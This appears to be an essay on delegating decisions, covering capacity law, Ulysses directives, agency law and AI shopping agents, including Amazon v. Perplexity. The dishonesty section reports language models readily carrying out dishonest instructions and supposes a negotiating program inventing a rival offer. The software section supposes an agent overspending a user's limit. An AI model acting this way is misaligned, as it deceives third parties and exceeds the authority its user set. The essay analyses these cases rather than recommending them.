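If a man's attorneys consider only his health and safety, they will probably choose a care home. If they try to decide as he would have decided, which lawyers call substituted judgement, he will stay at home. Supported decision-making means helping him make the decision himself. They might take him to the care home for lunch, show him photographs of the rooms, and ask him about moving on a morning when he is alert.

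English law combines all three. Nobody may treat him as unable to decide until they have tried to help him decide. After that, his attorneys must act in his best interests, which the Act defines broadly. They must consider his past and present wishes, especially anything he wrote down while he had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced him. They must also consult people such as his carers where practicable, and consider whether a less restrictive arrangement would work as well.

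The Act doesn't rank these considerations. An attorney complies by going through them and reasonably believing that the decision is in the donor's best interests. Nadia and Sami could therefore both follow the law carefully and still disagree about the care home.

Each approach goes wrong if they rely on it alone. If they consider only his safety, he could end up unhurt but miserable. If they use only substituted judgement, they could hold him to a remark he made in the kitchen when he was healthy, even if he is now frightened at night and cheers up whenever he has company. His present feelings are evidence too, and he may have been wrong back then about what this would be like.

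The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes the strongest position in favour of support. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Committee wants to abolish assessments of mental capacity. The Committee considers the concept flawed and thinks it is discriminatory to deny people legal capacity because of poor decision-making skills.

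The Committee is right that people often need better help with making decisions, rather than someone to decide for them. But some people can't decide even with support. If Nadia's father can't keep the question in mind long enough to answer it, a "supporter" who reports his decision is really making it, without an attorney's duties, and would be harder to hold to account than an attorney who openly decided for him. This is a good reason to keep some form of substitute decision-making, but not to offer less support. Heald and O'Connell, writing for the Law Society, report the barrister Alex Ruck Keene's point that the 2005 Act already leaves room for a supported decision-making scheme.

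The most promising option for the father might be a carer who stays overnight, if the family can afford one. That would respect what he used to want and deal with what frightens him now.

### Self-binding directives

Past and present wishes conflict most sharply when someone has asked in advance to be overruled. Nadia's friend Claire has bipolar disorder. In her last manic episode she stopped sleeping, gave away most of her savings and refused treatment. Now that she is well, she wants to instruct doctors in writing to admit her to hospital next time, even if she refuses.

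A self-binding directive is advance consent to involuntary hospital admission and treatment during a future mental health crisis, as defined in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022). It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while they sailed past the Sirens. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes only advance refusals binding; others must consider a written request for treatment but need not follow it.

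The best evidence on what patients think comes from a survey that Gergel and colleagues analysed. The charity Bipolar UK sent it to its mailing list in late 2017, and 932 people who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. One question asked whether it was a good idea to respect a person's advance care plan even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. In response, 719 people (77%) answered definitely or probably yes, 120 (13%) neither yes nor no, and 90 (10%) probably or definitely no.

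The researchers then studied the reasons given by 565 of the respondents. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 (89%) wrote that illness distorted their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as a lower risk of suicide. One respondent, who already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 opponents, 33 had practical worries, for example that a plan would go out of date, and 26 wrote that their thinking was still valid when they were unwell.

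Among the supporters, 36% had been detained under mental health law at least once, compared with 25% of the opponents. The second figure represents only 16 people, so the difference may mean little, but there is no sign here that detention had turned people against the idea.

The survey has serious limits. The response rate, including carers, was under 6%, and those who explained their answers were mostly white British, female and well educated. People who already cared about advance planning were probably more likely to reply. The question also asked about respecting a care plan and didn't mention force, so someone whose plan was to stay at home could have said yes without wanting doctors to admit anyone against their will. The written answers reduce this problem, since many clearly refer to overruling a refusal, and the researchers left out 56 that suggested confusion. Still, the 77% is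 best read as support for the general idea.

The main moral objection is that the directive wrongs the later Claire. Nurses will hold her down, and she is refusing now, whatever she wrote in March. One opponent, who claimed a right to make bad decisions, wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another said that mania was a happy and productive state in which they moved their life forward, and that psychiatrists couldn't see this. If they are right about their own lives, a directive would let a cautious self suppress a bolder one.

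Supporters reply that the later refusal doesn't have the same standing as the earlier request. Claire wrote the directive after several episodes, when she had time to think. When she is severely manic, she may be unable to weigh up what will happen if she goes untreated. If she lacks capacity, someone else will have to decide about her treatment, and it is more respectful to follow her instructions than a stranger's view of what is good for her. She is also the one who will live with the consequences when she recovers.

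This reply seems right for someone who has clearly lost capacity, provided that she wrote the directive freely and could change it whenever she was well. It also partly answers the opponents in the survey, because nobody who values their mania would have to sign a directive. They might still come under pressure to sign, and one opponent mentioned a very controlling family. An independent certificate like the one for a lasting power would help.

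The reply is less convincing early in an episode, when treatment could prevent the most damage. Some writers have proposed directives that would apply even while the person still had capacity, but most people in the survey seemed to assume that doctors would overrule them only after they had lost it. If Claire has slept three hours a night for a week and can still explain clearly why she doesn't want to go into hospital, doctors who admitted her would be overruling someone who can decide for herself. But her savings may already be gone if they wait until she loses capacity.

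## Informal agents, human and software

Most delegation involves no form, certificate or register. Suppose Nadia needs a used car and knows little about cars. She asks her friend Ben, who has owned a dozen old cars, to buy her something reliable for up to £5,000, and he agrees. In English law, this is enough to make Ben her agent, with authority to commit her to a contract with the seller. She doesn't have to pay him, and nothing has to be in writing.

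### What Ben has authority to do

Ben's express authority is what Nadia told him he could do, which is to buy a reliable used car for at most £5,000. He also has implied authority to do what the job reasonably requires, such as taking a car for a test drive or paying a mechanic to inspect it, and Nadia would have to repay him for the inspection. He has no authority to borrow money in her name. If her instructions are ambiguous, for instance about whether the £5,000 includes the inspection, he should, if possible, ask her what she meant.

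Apparent authority comes from what Nadia's words or conduct lead the seller to believe. Suppose she rings a dealer and says that Ben will be choosing a car for her, but doesn't mention the limit. If Ben then agrees to pay £5,600, she has to go through with the purchase even though she had told him not to make it, because she gave the dealer the wrong impression and the dealer had no way of knowing about the limit. Ben can't create apparent authority by himself, whatever he tells the dealer.

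Ratification is approval after the event. If Ben overspends and the dealer has only Ben's word that he is allowed to, Nadia can reject the deal, or accept it once she knows the important facts. If she accepts, she has to accept the whole deal, so she can't take the car and refuse the price. If she knows what he agreed to pay and starts driving the car to work, a court would probably treat that as acceptance.

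Here is how these rules would apply if Ben told the dealer that he was buying for Nadia:

| What happens | Must Nadia pay the dealer? | Where this leaves Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agrees to pay £4,800 | Yes | He has done what she asked |
| Ben agrees to pay £5,600 after Nadia told the dealer he could choose | Yes | He owes Nadia for any loss |
| Ben agrees to pay £5,600, and the dealer has only his word | No | The dealer can claim against him |
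| The same, but Nadia decides she wants the car | Yes | Usually nobody has a claim against him |

Taking the decision back can therefore mean telling two people. If Nadia changes her mind and rings Ben, she ends the authority she gave him. But if she has already told the dealer to expect him, she needs to ring the dealer as well. Once Ben has signed within his authority, she can't take the decision back by ringing either of them.

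### Unpaid agents and substitutes

Since Nadia isn't paying Ben, they probably have no contract, and he can usually drop the task before he starts without owing her anything. Once he acts for her, he has to take reasonable care.

The Court of Appeal decided a very similar case, *Chaudhry v Prabhakar*, in 1988. A young woman asked a friend who knew something about cars to find her a used one that had not been in an accident. He recommended a Volkswagen without asking about its history, though he had noticed that someone had straightened or replaced the bonnet. She bought it for £4,500 and later found that it had been in a serious crash and was unfit to drive. The court made the friend compensate her.

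One of the three judges was uneasy about this, because such a duty could make it risky to do a friend a favour. The friend's lawyer had also conceded that he owed her a duty of care, which makes the case a weaker precedent. But the result seems fair, because she had told him what mattered most to her, and he only had to be as careful as someone with his knowledge could be.

Ben must also be loyal. If the dealer secretly gives him £200 for choosing a particular car, he has to hand the money to Nadia, even if the car is excellent and he would have chosen it anyway. She asked him to choose for her, and even he may not know whether the money influenced his choice.

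Ben also can't pass the whole job to his cousin without Nadia's permission, because she picked him for his judgement. He can get help with tasks that don't require that judgement, such as collecting the paperwork. A written power of attorney limits substitutes for much the same reason.

### Asking a friend to order dinner

Suppose Ben reaches a restaurant before Nadia, and she texts him to order her anything without prawns. Friends don't normally intend to create legal relations by a request like this, so nobody would expect her to sue if he forgot.

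Scope and loyalty still apply. He may choose between the lamb and the risotto, but he shouldn't order prawns, or a £90 bottle of wine that they would both pay for. If he orders her the duck because he wants half of it, he has let her down slightly, though she may never find out. She can take the decision back with another text, until the kitchen starts cooking.

Nadia's reasons for letting Ben choose also differ between the car and dinner. She wants him to choose the car because he is likely to choose better. She may let him choose dinner just because she is late, is tired of making decisions, or wants the surprise of seeing what he picks, which she can't get by ordering for herself.

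### Whether asking Ben gives up autonomy

Some philosophers would say that Nadia has given up some autonomy in both cases. Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that autonomous people may do what someone else tells them, but only because they have judged for themselves that it is right. In his view, people who accept someone else's decision as final forfeit their autonomy but are still responsible for what they do.

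On this view, Nadia judges for herself if Ben explains why he recommends a Ford Fiesta and she agrees with his reasons, but not if she buys it simply because he chose it. Wolff allows that a forfeit can be narrow and reasonable, and gives the example of a patient who accepts whatever treatment a doctor prescribes but doesn't let the doctor decide legal questions too.

Wolff was mainly interested in citizens who obey the state, and his view is more convincing about moral questions than about technical ones. If Ben told Nadia to lie to the buyer of her old car about its brakes, she couldn't excuse herself by saying that she had left the decision to him. But it would be strange if self-government required her to form her own opinion of a gearbox, since she would have to rely on other people anyway, such as whoever wrote the service history.

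In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as a higher-level capacity to reflect on one's own desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's values. A person can use this capacity to decide not to choose. If Nadia has thought about how she wants to spend her Saturdays and doesn't want to spend them looking at used cars, she exercises her autonomy by asking Ben.

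Dworkin also required that the reflection be the person's own and not the product of manipulation. If Ben had spent years telling Nadia that she was hopeless with anything mechanical, because he liked being needed, her decision to ask him would be less autonomous than it looked, but his authority to buy the car would be the same.

Dworkin accepted that someone could wholeheartedly want to live at another person's command, and that this alone wouldn't make them less autonomous. Many people find this hard to believe. I'm reluctant to say it of someone who could never leave. Even if Nadia sincerely wanted Ben to run her whole life, she might later change her mind, and if she couldn't revoke the delegation, she would then have no say. Delegating decisions about one car or one dinner doesn't raise this problem.

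Joseph Raz, whose conditions of autonomy Danaher borrows, asked instead when it makes sense to follow someone else. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authority is normally justified if people who follow it are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them than if they tried to act on those reasons directly. Suppose Nadia would pick an unreliable car four times in ten, and Ben only once in ten. She wants a reliable car and is more likely to get one if she accepts his choice. If she overrules him whenever she disagrees, she will lose much of the benefit, because she will be the one mistaken in most of their disagreements.

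The test can give different results for different parts of the job. Ben is a better judge of rust than Nadia, but not of whether she would mind driving a bright orange car. At dinner he may be no better than she is at picking what she would like, so Raz's reason for following him is weak, though she still has the other reasons for asking. Raz also recognised that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. Most people would say this of choosing a husband or wife, even if their friends have better judgement.

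But Ben would be just as good at judging cars if Nadia had never asked him to. If he bought her one unasked, she could fairly object that it wasn't his decision, however good the car was. Raz's condition helps her decide whether to delegate, while Dworkin's account explains why the decision can still be hers after she delegates it. Wolff is right that she gives something up, since she can't defend the choice of this particular Fiesta, but for a used car it is usually enough that she can defend her choice of Ben.

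### What people pay to keep a decision

People sometimes keep a decision even when delegating would get them a better result. It is hard to tell whether they value making the decision themselves or expect the other person to do badly. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed an experiment to separate the two motives.

Participants played in pairs, one as principal and one as agent. Whoever held the decision chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal set the minimum effort the agent had to choose to be given the decision. If the agent's effort reached that minimum, the agent's choice counted. Otherwise, the principal's did.

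At exactly that minimum, the principal should be indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it. Each option amounts to a lottery, with some chance of a high payment and some chance of a low one. In a later part of the experiment, the principals saw the same lotteries without any decision attached, and stated how much certain money each was worth to them. The value of the decision itself is then

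v = D − K

where D is the certain amount that the principal considers as good as the delegation lottery, and K is the same for the lottery of keeping control. Suppose a principal values the lotteries at £16 and £14. As plain gambles, delegating is worth £2 more, yet the principal treated the two as equal when one of them came with control. Having control must have been worth the missing £2.

A large majority of participants put a positive value on making the decision themselves. On average, the delegation lottery had to be worth about 17% more than the control lottery before they would give up control. If Nadia had the same preference about cars, she would be as happy with a £4,300 car she chose as with a £5,000 car Ben chose.

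There is no particular reason to think she would. Participants were dealing with strangers who had their own interests, whereas Nadia has picked a friend who knows more than she does. She might well pay to avoid the decision. The preference also varies with the setting. Teams that reach decisions smoothly often show little or none of it, while teams that argue show a lot. Researchers who repeated the experiment in France and Japan were surprised to find that neither a wish for power over the other person nor for independence from them explained the result.

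The finding counts against treating delegation purely as a way to get better results. A person who gives something up to keep a decision isn't necessarily confused about the odds. The finding also gives designers a reason to ask users before taking a choice away from them, even when the software would choose better.

### Software that books, buys and negotiates

Nadia could give Ben's job to software. AI agents can search listings, compare prices, fill in forms, pay and exchange messages with a seller. Like a car that acts as its user's moral proxy, the software would act on her behalf, within a scope she has set and with some discretion about how to do the job.

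Software can already commit people to contracts. Under a US federal law from 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. But under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. Lawyers generally treat the program as an instrument that a person uses.

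If Ben overspends, the dealer and Nadia may each have a claim against him. The software has no money and owes no duties, so any claim has to be against a person or a company. Suppose Nadia privately tells the software to spend no more than £5,000 and it orders a £5,600 car from her usual account. The seller sees an ordinary order and will probably expect her to pay. She might have a claim against the software's provider, depending on consumer law and the provider's terms, which may limit what it owes her.

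Courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts. In 2017 a trading program sold cryptocurrency for about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange Quoine, and Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine in 2020. Because the program had no knowledge of its own, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing it to decide whether the seller had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake.

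Loyalty is a harder problem, because Ben must hand over to Nadia any secret payment he takes from the dealer, but no such duty automatically applies to a shopping program whose provider takes a commission from sellers. Legislators could impose that duty on the provider, or the provider could accept it by contract. Either would let Nadia hold the provider to account, which is most of what she needs from the law, though the software still wouldn't be loyal in the way a friend is.

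### Deciding what to delegate

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls proposed a general rule for delegating decisions to machines. People should keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They may cede a decision when there is a strong enough reason, such as a better result, but they should always be able to take it back. Floridi and Cowls call this a "decide-to-delegate" model, and also "meta-autonomy", Wheeler's word for what tennis players exercise when they delegate the choice of who serves to a racquet.

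The rule fits Dworkin's view well, and it lets Nadia delegate as much as she likes. Its weak point is that, although she can stop the software at any time, how far she can reverse what it has done depends partly on what it bought. Stopping it doesn't cancel a non-refundable hotel room, for example. British consumers have 14 days to cancel most goods they buy online from a business, but not a hotel booking for particular dates or a car from a private seller.

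Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles that a user might have. They define an AI agent's autonomy as how far its developers design it to operate without the user's involvement. Suppose Nadia wants software to book her a hotel near her father's hospital:

| Nadia's role | What the software does | How she can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with searches when she asks | She plans the work and makes the decisions |
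| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work with her | She can edit the plan or take over any step |
| Consultant | Plans and searches, and asks what she prefers | She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| Approver | Picks a hotel and asks before it pays | She can approve or refuse, and supply a password |
| Observer | Books the hotel without asking | She can read a log or use an emergency off-switch |

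The same software could work at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the software can do, much as Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-directedness from self-sufficiency. A very capable program might still consult Nadia at every step, while a simple one might run for months unattended.

Her role can also be weaker in practice than on paper. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will stop paying attention and approve whatever they see. If Nadia gets 40 requests a day and 39 are trivial, she may not look closely at the one to spend £900. A collaborator who edits the plan once might influence the result more than an approver who approves all 40 requests.

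They also propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A hotel or another program could use a certificate to see how much supervision to expect. Unlike the register of powers of attorney, the certificate wouldn't show what a particular user had authorised.

### When delegation to software is legitimate

Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that reliable software isn't enough, because the relation between user and software also has to be legitimate. He proposes five conditions:

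- Authorisation: users decide which activities to delegate and can withdraw permission. Accepting a platform's general terms doesn't count.
- Bounded scope: there are clear limits, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted tasks.
- Intelligible oversight: users can work out what the software did and why, though they needn't understand its code.
- Contestability: users can interrupt, revise or refuse what it does.
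- Preservation of practical capacities: repeated delegation doesn't wear away people's ability to supervise and judge.

Ben would meet most of these conditions without trying. Nadia asked him, gave him a limit, and can ring him to find out why he turned down the Vauxhall. Software designers have to build in equivalents, such as spending limits, activity logs and a way to undo actions. Mateescu applies the conditions to Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which can book restaurants and buy tickets in the background. The user starts each delegation, which satisfies the first condition, but Mateescu regards the long-term effects on users as an open question.

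That last condition is the most debatable. As evidence for it, Mateescu cites Gerlich's survey of 666 people, in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. He acknowledges that the survey didn't study delegation to agents. It also can't show whether using the tools weakens critical thinking, since people who dislike thinking hard may use them more.

Nadia's request to Ben is legitimate even though she learned nothing about cars. Mateescu does not suggest otherwise, and he accepts that delegation is often necessary. But she needs to keep enough judgement to notice if the agent is doing badly, which is much less than she would need to do the job herself. Knowing Ben gives her some of that judgement. If software handled her shopping, travel and bills out of sight, she could lose track of what things cost and have little basis for questioning its decisions.

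### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegating can also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Honest reports would average 3.5, so always reporting a six would earn about 71% more.

Some participants reported their own rolls, while others left the reporting to a machine. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, participants could instruct the machine by specifying what to report for each roll, by training it on examples from an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player, or by setting a goal on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

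According to Scientific American, only around 5% of participants were dishonest when they reported the numbers themselves, but 88% were dishonest when they set the machine a goal. Setting a goal let them benefit from cheating without spelling it out, while writing a rule that turns every two into a six is much harder to see as anything but lying.

In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to people or to large language models. They didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions that named the task reduced this compliance, though they usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may comply less often, but people would still be tempted to give software a vague goal and not ask how the software met it.

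If Nadia asks her friend Ben to get the lowest price he can, he will probably haggle without inventing a rival offer, and he may refuse to invent one even if she asks. A negotiating program told only to get the lowest price might invent one, and she might never find out. A friend's conscience usually sets unspoken limits on what he will do for her, but with software the designer or the user has to state those limits. Nadia would still bear some responsibility for a lie if she had made it likely and deliberately avoided noticing it.

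### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Even if Nadia has authorised software to shop for her, the shop may object. The leading American case on this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an AI assistant that can find and buy things. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon throughout.

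Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products weren't welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). According to FindLaw's summary, she reasoned that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

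On August 4 the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without permission, and the judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses how narrow it is. The judges ruled only on what "access" means in these laws, and said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents.

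Calling the assistant a tool is reasonable for a law about hacking, but it doesn't fully describe who controls the shopping. Unlike an ordinary tool, the assistant sends its maker pictures of what it is working on and waits for instructions. Nadia chooses to buy a pushchair for her niece, but Perplexity's system has a large influence on which one she gets. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways.

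Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by AI agents (MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The ruling would lose its main factual basis if it emerged that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly.

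Amazon has also begun to block Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that the company first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Constantin notes that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

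Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair to a company that sends thousands of orders through its own system, but less fair to Nadia, who is using her own account and could have sent Ben with a list. Amazon has a good case for asking software to identify itself, since it can't deal with a faulty agent that it can't recognise. Its case for excluding agents altogether is weaker, because it also has a commercial interest in shoppers seeing its advertisements. Perplexity isn't neutral either, because it wants the same customers.

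The ruling may also have moved legal risk towards users. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's post, asks what legal position Perplexity's customers are in if Perplexity isn't the one gaining access. The judges expressly left Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. Nadia can authorise software to act for her, but not to enter a shop that has excluded it. If she sends it anyway, she may have broken her contract with the shop.
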